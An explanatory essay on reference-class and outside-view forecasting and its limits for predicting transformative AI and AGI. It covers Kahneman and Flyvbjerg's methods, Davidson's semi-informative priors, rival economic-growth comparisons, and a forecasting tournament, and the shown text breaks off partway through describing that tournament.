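# Independence of expert opinions and the limits of outside-view reasoning in AI forecasting

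## How forecasting from similar cases works

AI forecasting means predicting whether and when machines will reach particular levels of ability, and what will follow if they do. Most of the debate concerns two milestones. Transformative AI would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed skilled people in most intellectual work. Neither milestone has an agreed test, so two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different events.

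Hardly anyone can work out from first principles when an AI milestone will arrive, and newcomers to the debate soon meet two shortcuts. One is to forecast from the history of similar cases, for example by arguing that things like this usually take longer than their builders expect. The other is to defer to informed people, for example by pointing out that most experts agree. Both methods give a number to someone who has no theory of how AI will develop, which is a real advantage when the theories are poor. But they can also fail without any outward sign, because the past cases may be unlike the present one and the experts who agree may have taken their opinion from one another.

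A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present case to help predict it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. Reference-class forecasting means predicting a case from the recorded outcomes in its reference class.

### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. As he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters after about a year, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, what had become of other teams at the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished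 in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he ranked the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later.

Fox's private estimate had agreed with everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast. Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. The inside view is a forecast built from the details and causal workings of the case at hand, such as the chapters still to write and the speed of the last two. The outside view, in its original sense, is reference-class forecasting, which means setting those details aside and forecasting from what happened to similar projects. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique, and that they are too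 optimistic because they neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

A plan lists the steps that lead to success and leaves out events like the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with the bureaucracy that delayed the textbook. Each mishap is unlikely on its own, but if a project faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 64%. Records of finished projects already include the resulting delays, so a forecaster who uses those records does not have to imagine what might go wrong.

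Fox's figures can also serve to explain odds, which the weighing of expert opinion will need. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Six teams in ten finished and four did not, so the odds of finishing were 6 to 4, or 3 to 2. Now suppose, with an invented number, that a team holds a written commitment from the ministry, and that such commitments are twice as common among teams that go on to finish as among teams that give up. That factor of two is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining the two is multiplication:

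new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of finishing rise from 3:2 to 3:1, and the probability from 60% to 75%. Evidence that turns up equally often in both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate, however encouraging it feels. The team's good first year probably had a likelihood ratio close to 1, since the teams that later gave up had presumably reached the same stage in good spirits.

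Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

### The procedure, step by step

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for public works. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. The last is easier to follow in two parts.

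The forecaster first chooses the class, which has to be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the project. For the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi grouped schemes whose risk of cost overrun was statistically similar. They put motorways in the same category as cycle paths and bus lanes, and metros in the same category as high-speed rail. Schemes in a category need to be alike in how far their costs run over, even if they differ as much in other ways as a motorway and a cycle path.

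The next step is to find the distribution of outcomes among the similar cases. Flyvbjerg had data on 172 completed road projects. The cost overrun was no more than 10% in 40% of them, and no more than 32% in 80% of them.

The planner then places the new project in that distribution by deciding how much risk of an overrun to accept. If a motorway has a budget of £100 million and the planner accepts a 20% risk, the planner adds 32% and asks for £132 million. A funder with many projects can offset losses on some with savings on others, and so might accept a 50% risk and add 15%. Reducing the risk to 10% requires adding 45%. For rail, the additions are 57% for a 20% risk, 40% for a 50% risk and 68% for a 10% risk.

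Last, the forecaster adjusts for what is special about the case. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes this as judging whether the project is more or less risky than the projects in its class. Flyvbjerg lets managers add less to their estimates only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects. Kahneman is less strict about what may count. In his example, someone guessing the height of a woman from New York starts with the average for the city, then raises the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

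The first practical use of the method came in 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives a reference class of 46 rail projects for it. The promoters started from a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, to reach about £320 million. By Flyvbjerg's account, the reviewing engineers, Ove Arup, applied the additions for rail projects and arrived at £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They also considered lowering these estimates, which advanced risk analysis might have justified, but the promoters had not done any.

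### Does it forecast better?

Flyvbjerg's case for the method starts with the poor record of conventional forecasts. After adjusting for inflation, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Rail passenger numbers were on average 51.4% below forecast. The cost records span 70 years and show no sign of improvement. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data or crude models caused the errors, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as the models improved, but they do neither. He attributes them to optimism and to deliberate understatement by promoters competing for funds.

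These figures are strong evidence that project planners err in a predictable direction. They are weaker evidence that reference classes correct this error, because none of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed used one, so the data can't be used to compare the two methods. The Edinburgh exercise did not settle the matter either, since its immediate result was a re-evaluation of the tram. Overruns also vary widely within a class. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation is 62.4 percentage points, nearly twice the average overrun, so the class is much more useful for correcting a budget that covers many projects than for predicting the overrun on one bridge.

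Later work on public projects raises further doubts. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of one megaproject, the Signalling Programme, is subtitled "The inaccuracy of reference class forecasting". Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, asks whether a method designed to correct honest mistakes can work in the public sector, where politics influences the estimates. Flyvbjerg himself thinks the method has little potential where promoters do not want accurate numbers.

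A randomised experiment gives better evidence about forecasting in general. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the design and results. The questions were mostly geopolitical and covered events between a month and a year ahead. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of online volunteers, won the tournament. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of at most an hour and gave the others no training.

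The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5. One who always answers 80% and is right four times in five scores 0.08 on each success and 1.28 on each failure, for an average of 0.32.

| Tournament year | No training (forecasters) | Training (forecasters) | Improvement |
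|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario module | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

This is a good improvement for an hour's reading, and it recurred in all four years. Mellers and colleagues (2014), who covered the first two years, found that training improved both calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and resolution (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not). However, the analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Random assignment prevents keener people from choosing the training, but the groups could still differ in who stayed.

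In its first year, the project tested two training modules against each other. The probability module covered comparison classes, base rates, averaging several estimates, using statistical models and watching for common biases. The scenario module, which is much closer to the inside view, had people challenge their assumptions, identify the causes at work and think through best and worst cases. The two did equally well. From the second year a single module combined them, and by the third it included advice on when to revise a forecast, how to review past mistakes, and political matters such as who holds power and what institutions normally do. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question (4.27 in the third year, against 1.90 in the untrained group), so part of the gain may come from effort.

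The experiment therefore supports a set of habits that includes using base rates. The evidence for base rates in particular is correlational. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principle they had used in each explanation they wrote. Explanations that cited comparison classes were associated with an average standardised Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for explanations with no principle ticked, and Kokotajlo notes that this was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. But the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class. They may have used one mainly when a good one was available, and the better forecasters may have used them more often.

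Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting with the inside view. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, concluded in 2019 that forecasters should use the outside view far more than they naturally do. He also conceded that questions about geopolitics within the year provide no direct evidence of how predictable advanced AI is.

### When a base rate deserves trust

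A little algebra shows what the method depends on. Let *r* be the frequency in the records, *p* the underlying rate of the process that produced them, and *q* the chance of the outcome in the case at hand. The forecaster uses *r* as an estimate of *q*, and the error has two parts:

r − q = (r − p) + (p − q)

The first part is luck in the sample. With *n* independent cases, its typical size is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate is 80%, this is about 3 percentage points for 172 cases, 6 points for 46 and 18 points for five, which is why forecasters need many recorded cases. Small classes are most misleading when they are unanimous. Five precedents that all went the same way can look like a firm rule, but a process with an underlying rate of only 55% produces such a run about one time in twenty.

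The second part is the difference between the new case and the class, and adding more records does not reduce it. It tends to grow with the size of the class, because a forecaster who wants more cases usually has to accept less similar ones. Close similarity is therefore a separate condition, and meeting it makes it harder to gather many cases.

The process must also stay the same over time, because *p* describes past cases and *q* a future one. Flyvbjerg found no improvement over 70 years, which suggests a stable process. But National Highways, the government company that delivers England's major roads, completed 138 large schemes between 2001 and 2016 with a typical overrun of only 2.4%, and 42% of them came in on or under budget. Even if its baselines don't exactly match Flyvbjerg's, a planner who added 15% to each of those budgets based on the older records would often have asked for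 too much. The method itself may have helped reduce overruns, because the UK government has required allowances for optimism in transport budgets since 2004, and a budget that already includes one is harder to exceed.

Finally, the cases must not have been selected by their outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 projects finish, and people remember all of the successes but only half of the failures. The success rate they remember is then 60 out of 80, or 75%. Fox was working from memory, and abandoned textbooks are easy to forget, so his estimate that 40% failed may have been too low. Flyvbjerg's 172 roads were all completed, so a planner can use them to estimate cost overruns on finished roads, but not the chance that a road is never finished.

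Transformative AI makes all of these conditions hard to meet. It has never arrived before, so any reference class has to consist of other kinds of events, and which ones to use is disputed. Flyvbjerg grants that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes without precedent. But a claim that one's own case has no precedent deserves some suspicion. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers, and describes "our project is unique" as a mantra in the trade. A city's first tunnel still has plenty of precedents in other cities, and anyone who calls AI unprecedented has to show that it doesn't likewise have precedents elsewhere.

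### How "outside view" came to cover other methods

By 2021 Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* he responds to someone who had told him that only outside-view considerations could help us understand an AGI takeoff (the period in which AI passes human ability), since no one has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

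Kokotajlo explains the mistake by arguing that "outside view" no longer means reference-class forecasting. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he lists what people now call the outside view. Besides reference classes, the list includes continuing a trend, averaging several methods by feel, and adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias. It also includes deferring to a large group, distrusting claims because they sound like science fiction, and citing a "prior" that may be only a hunch. A second list, of what people call the inside view, ranges from detailed causal models to deference towards a few trusted people, so deference can count as either view depending on how many people it involves. A well-known model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appears on both lists. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

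Some of the harm is confusion, because a listener who hears that something is unlikely "on the outside view" cannot tell whether the claim rests on a dataset or a feeling. Kokotajlo's more serious charge is that untested methods get credit earned by a tested one. In the original research, for example, forecasters corrected for bias by using a reference class, and data determined the size of the correction. Someone who says "there is a bias towards short timelines, so I will lengthen mine" picks the size by intuition and usually leaves out any biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo says he used to misuse the term too, and his 2019 review is an example. It treats "outside view" as another name for reference-class forecasting, then offers as strong evidence for it the fact that simple trend extrapolations had beaten the human experts in an earlier tournament of Tetlock's, although trend extrapolation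 is a different method. He proposes dropping both terms and naming the actual method instead, since he thinks every method on both lists has its place.

Some readers agreed that people misuse the terms "inside view" and "outside view" but still wanted to keep them. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay argued that the two lists differ in kind, because the items on the outside list involve finding patterns and treating them as evidence, while those on the inside list involve reasoning about mechanisms and causes. This reviewer thought the labels help people follow what an argument is meant to do, as long as nobody takes "outside" to mean scientifically proven. Another reviewer objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that the point of setting a word aside for a while is to recover its purpose. Kokotajlo called the more moderate advice sensible but stood by his own. He doubts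 that whatever the items on each list have in common matters for how much to believe a forecast.

One commenter disagreed that the lists are such a jumble, arguing that most items on the outside list are forms of statistical reasoning with an unusual reference class. Extrapolating a trend relies on how seldom long-running trends stop abruptly, and deferring to experts relies on how often experts in that field are right. Distrust of strange claims also uses a reference class. Someone who reads on a flyer that politicians are hoarding a cure for cancer can dismiss it without knowing any medicine, because nearly all such claims on flyers are false. The commenter also thought that most intellectuals use this kind of reasoning too little, and that Tetlock's results lend it at least some support.

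This reply is right about the form of the arguments, and it weakens the complaint that the category is arbitrary, but it does much less to answer the charge of borrowed credit. The commenter grants that Tetlock's forecasters probably almost never used the strangeness of a claim as a reason, in which case the tournaments did not test it. A class of "claims that sound strange" also has to meet the same conditions as a class of roads, which would require a list of strange-sounding predictions about technology, compiled by someone who didn't know which came true. Similarly, an appeal to experts becomes reference-class forecasting only once someone has counted how often comparable majorities were right on comparable questions. Without that count, a forecaster has to judge the likelihood ratio of the experts' agreement directly, by asking how much more probable that agreement would be if their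 claim were true than if it were false.

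## Which past cases to compare transformative AI with

Someone forecasting transformative AI has several sets of past cases to choose from and no agreed way of choosing, unlike a planner estimating the cost of a motorway, who can look up other motorways. Transformative AI would be a new technology, but also a goal that a research field has pursued for decades, a change in how fast the economy grows and, on some views, the arrival of a more capable species. Each description suggests different precedents with different outcomes. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The logician John Venn described it in the 1860s, explaining that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and that an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another.

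In everyday work, data usually settles which past cases to use for comparison. An insurer who can't decide whether to group drivers by age or by postcode can try both on old policies and keep whichever better predicts later claims. A forecaster of AGI can't do this. Past cases show how often something happened within a class, but not whether AI belongs in that class. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no resolved forecasts on which to calibrate its methods.

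### How much the choice matters

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected base rates for a related question, whether superhuman AGI would wipe out humanity. Some of the fifty-year figures are these:

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.69% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.94% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
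| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | near 0 to 58.5% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |

The average for capable species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. Even within one class, the estimate depends heavily on judgement. For example, the species figure falls from 6.69% to 0.52% with a geometric mean, which gives small values more influence. Across the classes, estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

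Arguments that rest on such numbers tend to stall. Suppose a sceptic says that most inventions hailed as world-changing turn out not to be, and a worried opponent answers that many large animals died out soon after humans reached their continent. Real cases support both claims, but they don't show which set of cases AI resembles more, so the obvious response for each person is to offer another reference class. People in the field call this reference-class tennis. It is especially unproductive when people choose a class after seeing what number it gives, because the class then adds nothing to the opinion they started with.

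Freitas-Groff thinks this objection is informative but not very damaging. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or a low number. Here, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. Identifying these comparisons seems useful even to someone who distrusts all the numbers. The range is less reliable because it covers only the classes that somebody thought to include.

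### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the most explicit attempt to estimate a date for AGI from reference classes. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering the detailed evidence. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks when someone should expect AGI to arrive if they had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

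The simplest version treats every year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases amounts to pretending that one success and one failure happened before the counting began. After *n* real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2). The rule works badly for AI. Someone at Dartmouth who used it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

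Davidson's remedy is to start with more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and β imaginary failures, the chance on the first trial is 1/(1 + β), which he calls the first-trial probability. After *n* real failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(1 + β + n). To find the chance that the next *m* years all fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure, and nearly everything cancels:

(β + n)/(β + n + 1) × (β + n + 1)/(β + n + 2) × … × (β + n + m − 1)/(β + n + m) = (β + n)/(β + n + m)

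The chance of at least one success within *m* years is what remains:

m/(β + n + m)

β is the number of years within which success has a 50% chance, as judged before any trials have taken place. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means β is 299, so it describes someone who in 1956 thought AGI had a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

Assuming that no system yet meets Davidson's definition, 70 years had passed without success by 2026. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives a probability of success in the next ten years of 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. Starting from 1/100 gives 5.6%, and Laplace's 1/2 gives 12%.

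Seventy years of failure lower the estimated chance of AGI less than one might expect. Someone who started with a yearly chance of 1/300 would now put it at 1/370. Davidson concludes that "people have been trying for ages" is a poor argument for a very low probability. On this model, anyone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures reduce optimists' estimates more. However easy someone thought AGI was in 1956, β can't fall below zero, so the chance for the next ten years can't exceed 10/80, or 12.5%.

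### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Since the answer depends so heavily on the first-trial probability, this is where the reference classes come in. Davidson uses four:

| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
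| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant to AGI, while the ambitious technologies are the most relevant but have the worst data. Davidson lists 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years, but the list includes only successes, so he has to guess how much to correct for the missing failures. The technologies under development in 2020 serve as a check on the method. If each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect an implausible number of technological revolutions each decade.

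He settles on 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and calls all the arguments fairly weak. He says a reasonable person could differ from his individual figures by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, flying to the moon and turning lead into gold. He was not sure what numbers those would produce. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain-language guide to the model, stresses that the choice of classes greatly affects the conclusions.

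The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the work before publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasted ideal mathematical papers, whose introductions make the assumptions and conclusions clear, with papers whose readers have to dig for key assumptions. Here readers have to dig for the 1/300, an input they can reject even though the algebra is sound.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* made a more basic complaint. They saw no clear sense in which AI research had a "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials, and called the approach useless. Davidson's defence is that nobody has to believe in the trials, because they are just a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers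 must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about fifty years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, provided both gave the same chance of success in the first century. This is a good answer to the worry about the shape of the model, but 1/300 is still a guess.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for a field that has grown as fast as AI. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years, or as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

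For research effort, he treats the first-trial probability of 1/300 as right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had grown at about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains roughly two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials, and both the failed and future trials in the formula increase by that factor. The next table gives the resulting chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026, if growth has stayed at that rate. It also gives the chance if failures are counted only from 2000, around when, by one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy a machine with as much computing power as a human brain.

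| First-trial probability | Years, from 1956 | Years, from 2000 | Research effort, from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% | 12% |

Steady growth raises a pessimist's estimate much more than an optimist's, because it multiplies the number of past failures as well as the number of future trials. To exceed the 12.5% ceiling without discarding early failures, the coming years have to contain more trials per year than the past ones did. Measuring trials by growth in computing power can have this effect. By Davidson's figures, the largest computation grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. If spending on the largest training run reached $100 billion by 2036, the largest computation would grow by about six more factors of ten in 16 years, and the ceiling for that period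 would rise from 20% to about 26%.

His more cautious assumption was $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. A forecaster who measures progress in computing power therefore has to count many more failed trials since 2020 than the cautious case assumed. Whether this makes the next ten years look more promising depends on whether the growth continues.

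Choosing a much earlier starting date has much less effect when early years are given less weight. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, counting every year since then as a full trial lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But less technical progress happened in a year in ancient Egypt than in 1990. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate from 1/300 falls only from 4.2% to around 3%.

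His central estimates in 2021 for AGI by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting computing power. The computing power estimate is so high partly because he gave half the weight to versions with a late start. After combining the three and reserving some probability for AGI being impossible, he published central estimates of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

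These figures leave out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were plainly far from AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that the same omission could now make the figures too low.

### The rival comparisons

Davidson uses the great transformations of the past to argue that such events are rare, while Hanson sees a pattern in much the same history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided the history of world output into hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, and each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as a weak hint that another mode might appear within a century, with an economy that doubles in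 days. Machines that can replace human workers are an obvious possible cause.

The transitions to farming and to industry can support very different estimates depending on the unit of time. Two transitions in about ten thousand years come to 1 in 5,000 per year. Davidson assumes that the chance depends on how much technical progress happens in a year, and gets an upper limit of 1 in 130. Hanson measures each era by how much the economy grew. Two cases are too few to show which unit is right.

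David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. In its simplest form, without the random shocks he included, the economy *y* grows according to

dy/dt = a · y^(1 + b), with b above zero

so the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If every doubling took 70% as long as the previous one, for example, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a little over three times the length of the first. The fitted curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, and Roodman's median was around 2047. Nobody expects infinite output. The case for taking the curve seriously is that richer societies supported more people, who had more ideas, and that AI could restore this feedback now that population growth has slowed. Against it, the oldest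 output figures are little better than educated guesses, and world growth has been slower since the 1960s when it should have sped up.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies with uses in almost every industry. They grant that such technologies transform society, but argue that the transformation takes decades, because organisations have to find uses for an invention and then rearrange themselves around it. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

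This conflicts with the idea of an economy that doubles in days. Electricity and the internet both arrived within Hanson's industrial mode, and neither started a new one. The dispute is therefore over whether AI will be another invention of that kind or will start a new mode, as only farming and industry have so far. If people have to fit AI into their firms and laws, the electric motor's forty-year delay is a sensible guide. If AI systems could do most of that work themselves, there would be less reason to expect such a delay, although regulators and customers could still be slow to accept the result.

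Sceptics often point to the record of AI predictions instead. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Failed predictions like his are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are a flawed reference class for AGI itself, because until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must have been wrong. The record would look equally bad whether AGI were one year away or three hundred, so the failures alone are little evidence of how far away it is. The formula also already accounts for the lack of AGI since 1956, so anyone who lowers its result because past predictions failed is partly counting the same evidence twice.

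The comparison with a more capable species concerns what happens after AGI arrives and does not help predict when it will arrive. Freitas-Groff gives the main reason for using it: most arguments that superhuman AI would be dangerous are about intelligence or sudden gains in capability as such, so they should also apply to intelligent animals and can be checked against what happened when such animals appeared. But the high figures come mostly from humans, who may be exceptional even among clever species, and the biological causes of extinction may have little in common with anything AI would do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison outright and object to treating AI as a separate species.

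In some of these disputes, people are answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and they attribute much of the apparent disagreement over AGI to people having different targets in mind. Davidson's number is for capability and the history of electric motors is about deployment, so a person could accept both. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

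### Does a new kind of event have a reference class?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, thinks most of these comparisons are only analogies, not reference classes. He debated the point with Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and returned to it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He argues that the experiments that established the outside view dealt with closely similar cases, such as students estimating when they would finish an essay. The same causes were at work each time, so past outcomes were informative about the new one. AGI and the invention of farming can both be described as "a big change in the economy", but a mind that can improve its own design works by different causes from farming. Yudkowsky also objects to people using the phrase "outside view" to shut down a discussion of causes.

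His point about causes is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that a detailed theory of the new event is any better. Hanson replied in the 2008 debate that new theories are very easy to invent and most of them are useless. People find out which ones work by trying them on familiar cases where they can check the results. An unprecedented event is the worst place to rely on a theory that has never passed such a check, so the forecaster should fall back on ideas that have worked elsewhere, even if they fit loosely.

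Hanson's reply itself relies on a reference class, namely detailed theories about new kinds of events. No one seems to have compiled the track record of such theories, which would include some striking successes. Before 1945, a forecaster who relied on the history of explosives would have expected the next one to be somewhat stronger than TNT. Physicists at Los Alamos correctly expected a bomb thousands of times as powerful for its weight, although their bets on the size of the first explosion ranged from zero to about twice the true figure. The bomb was new, but its designers had measured many of the relevant nuclear reactions in the laboratory.

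Computer chips provide a less dramatic example. For decades engineers made chips faster by shrinking the transistors. Robert Dennard and colleagues explained in 1974 why this worked, and noted that one kind of leakage current did not shrink with everything else. Around 2004 leakage helped stop clock speeds from rising. The industry had warned in its 2001 roadmap that known solutions might run out as early as 2003, but it kept publishing clock-speed targets that proved much too high, and did not cut them sharply until 2007. So people who knew a well-tested theory had early warning from it that the trend might break, and still misjudged what would follow.

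In both examples the theory had already passed the kind of check Hanson asks for, which suggests that novelty alone does not determine whether a forecaster should rely on a theory or a reference class. Theories of how an AGI would improve itself have less support, because nobody has observed the later stages that matter most. Yudkowsky may well be right that no close reference class exists. If so, the range of uncertainty is wide, and a forecaster does not narrow it by replacing a loose base rate with a confident story.

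### Tests for a class

Reference-class forecasting still requires enough similar cases, a stable process and a record that includes the failures. Because people can choose among so many reference classes for AI, a few further checks are worth making before using a number from any of them.

A reference class has to track the same kind of outcome as the forecast. Records of how long factories took to adopt motors, or of which mammals went extinct, can't be used to estimate when AGI will be invented. Before seeing the estimate a class gives, the forecaster should also explain what its cases share with AI that would produce the outcome. Davidson can do this for technologies that a well-funded field is trying to build, since sustained effort is a plausible cause of success, but the link to AI is much weaker for mathematical conjectures.

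It also helps to redraw the reference class in ways that an opponent would accept, to see how much the estimate changes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting trials by research effort instead of years roughly doubles the estimate, which is tolerable if the decision would be the same at 3% and 5%. If the result moves from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 130, as it does for the two great transitions, reporting the range is better than picking a figure from it.

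Finally, the number should also work for other members of the class. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that Davidson's prior ought to apply equally to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson suggested testing his method on a list of what people in 1920 thought would be the big developments of the twentieth century, but he left this for future research. Under his formula, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that about 25% of comparable goals should succeed within a hundred years of serious effort, and 1/100 implies about 50%. Forty reasonably independent goals would be enough to tell the two apart, because the sampling error would be only 7 or 8 percentage points. The hard part would be finding forty that people wrote down at the time, including those since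 forgotten.

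## How base rates and trends have fared on AI questions

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but forecasters have answered many smaller questions about AI whose outcomes are now known, such as how well models would do on a given exam by a given year. Their results give a rough idea of when it works best to expect little change, continue a trend, or trust a detailed story about what will happen.

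### A tournament with known answers

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 people. Some were experts in these fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, while Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

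The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their answers. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On questions that would take decades to resolve, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

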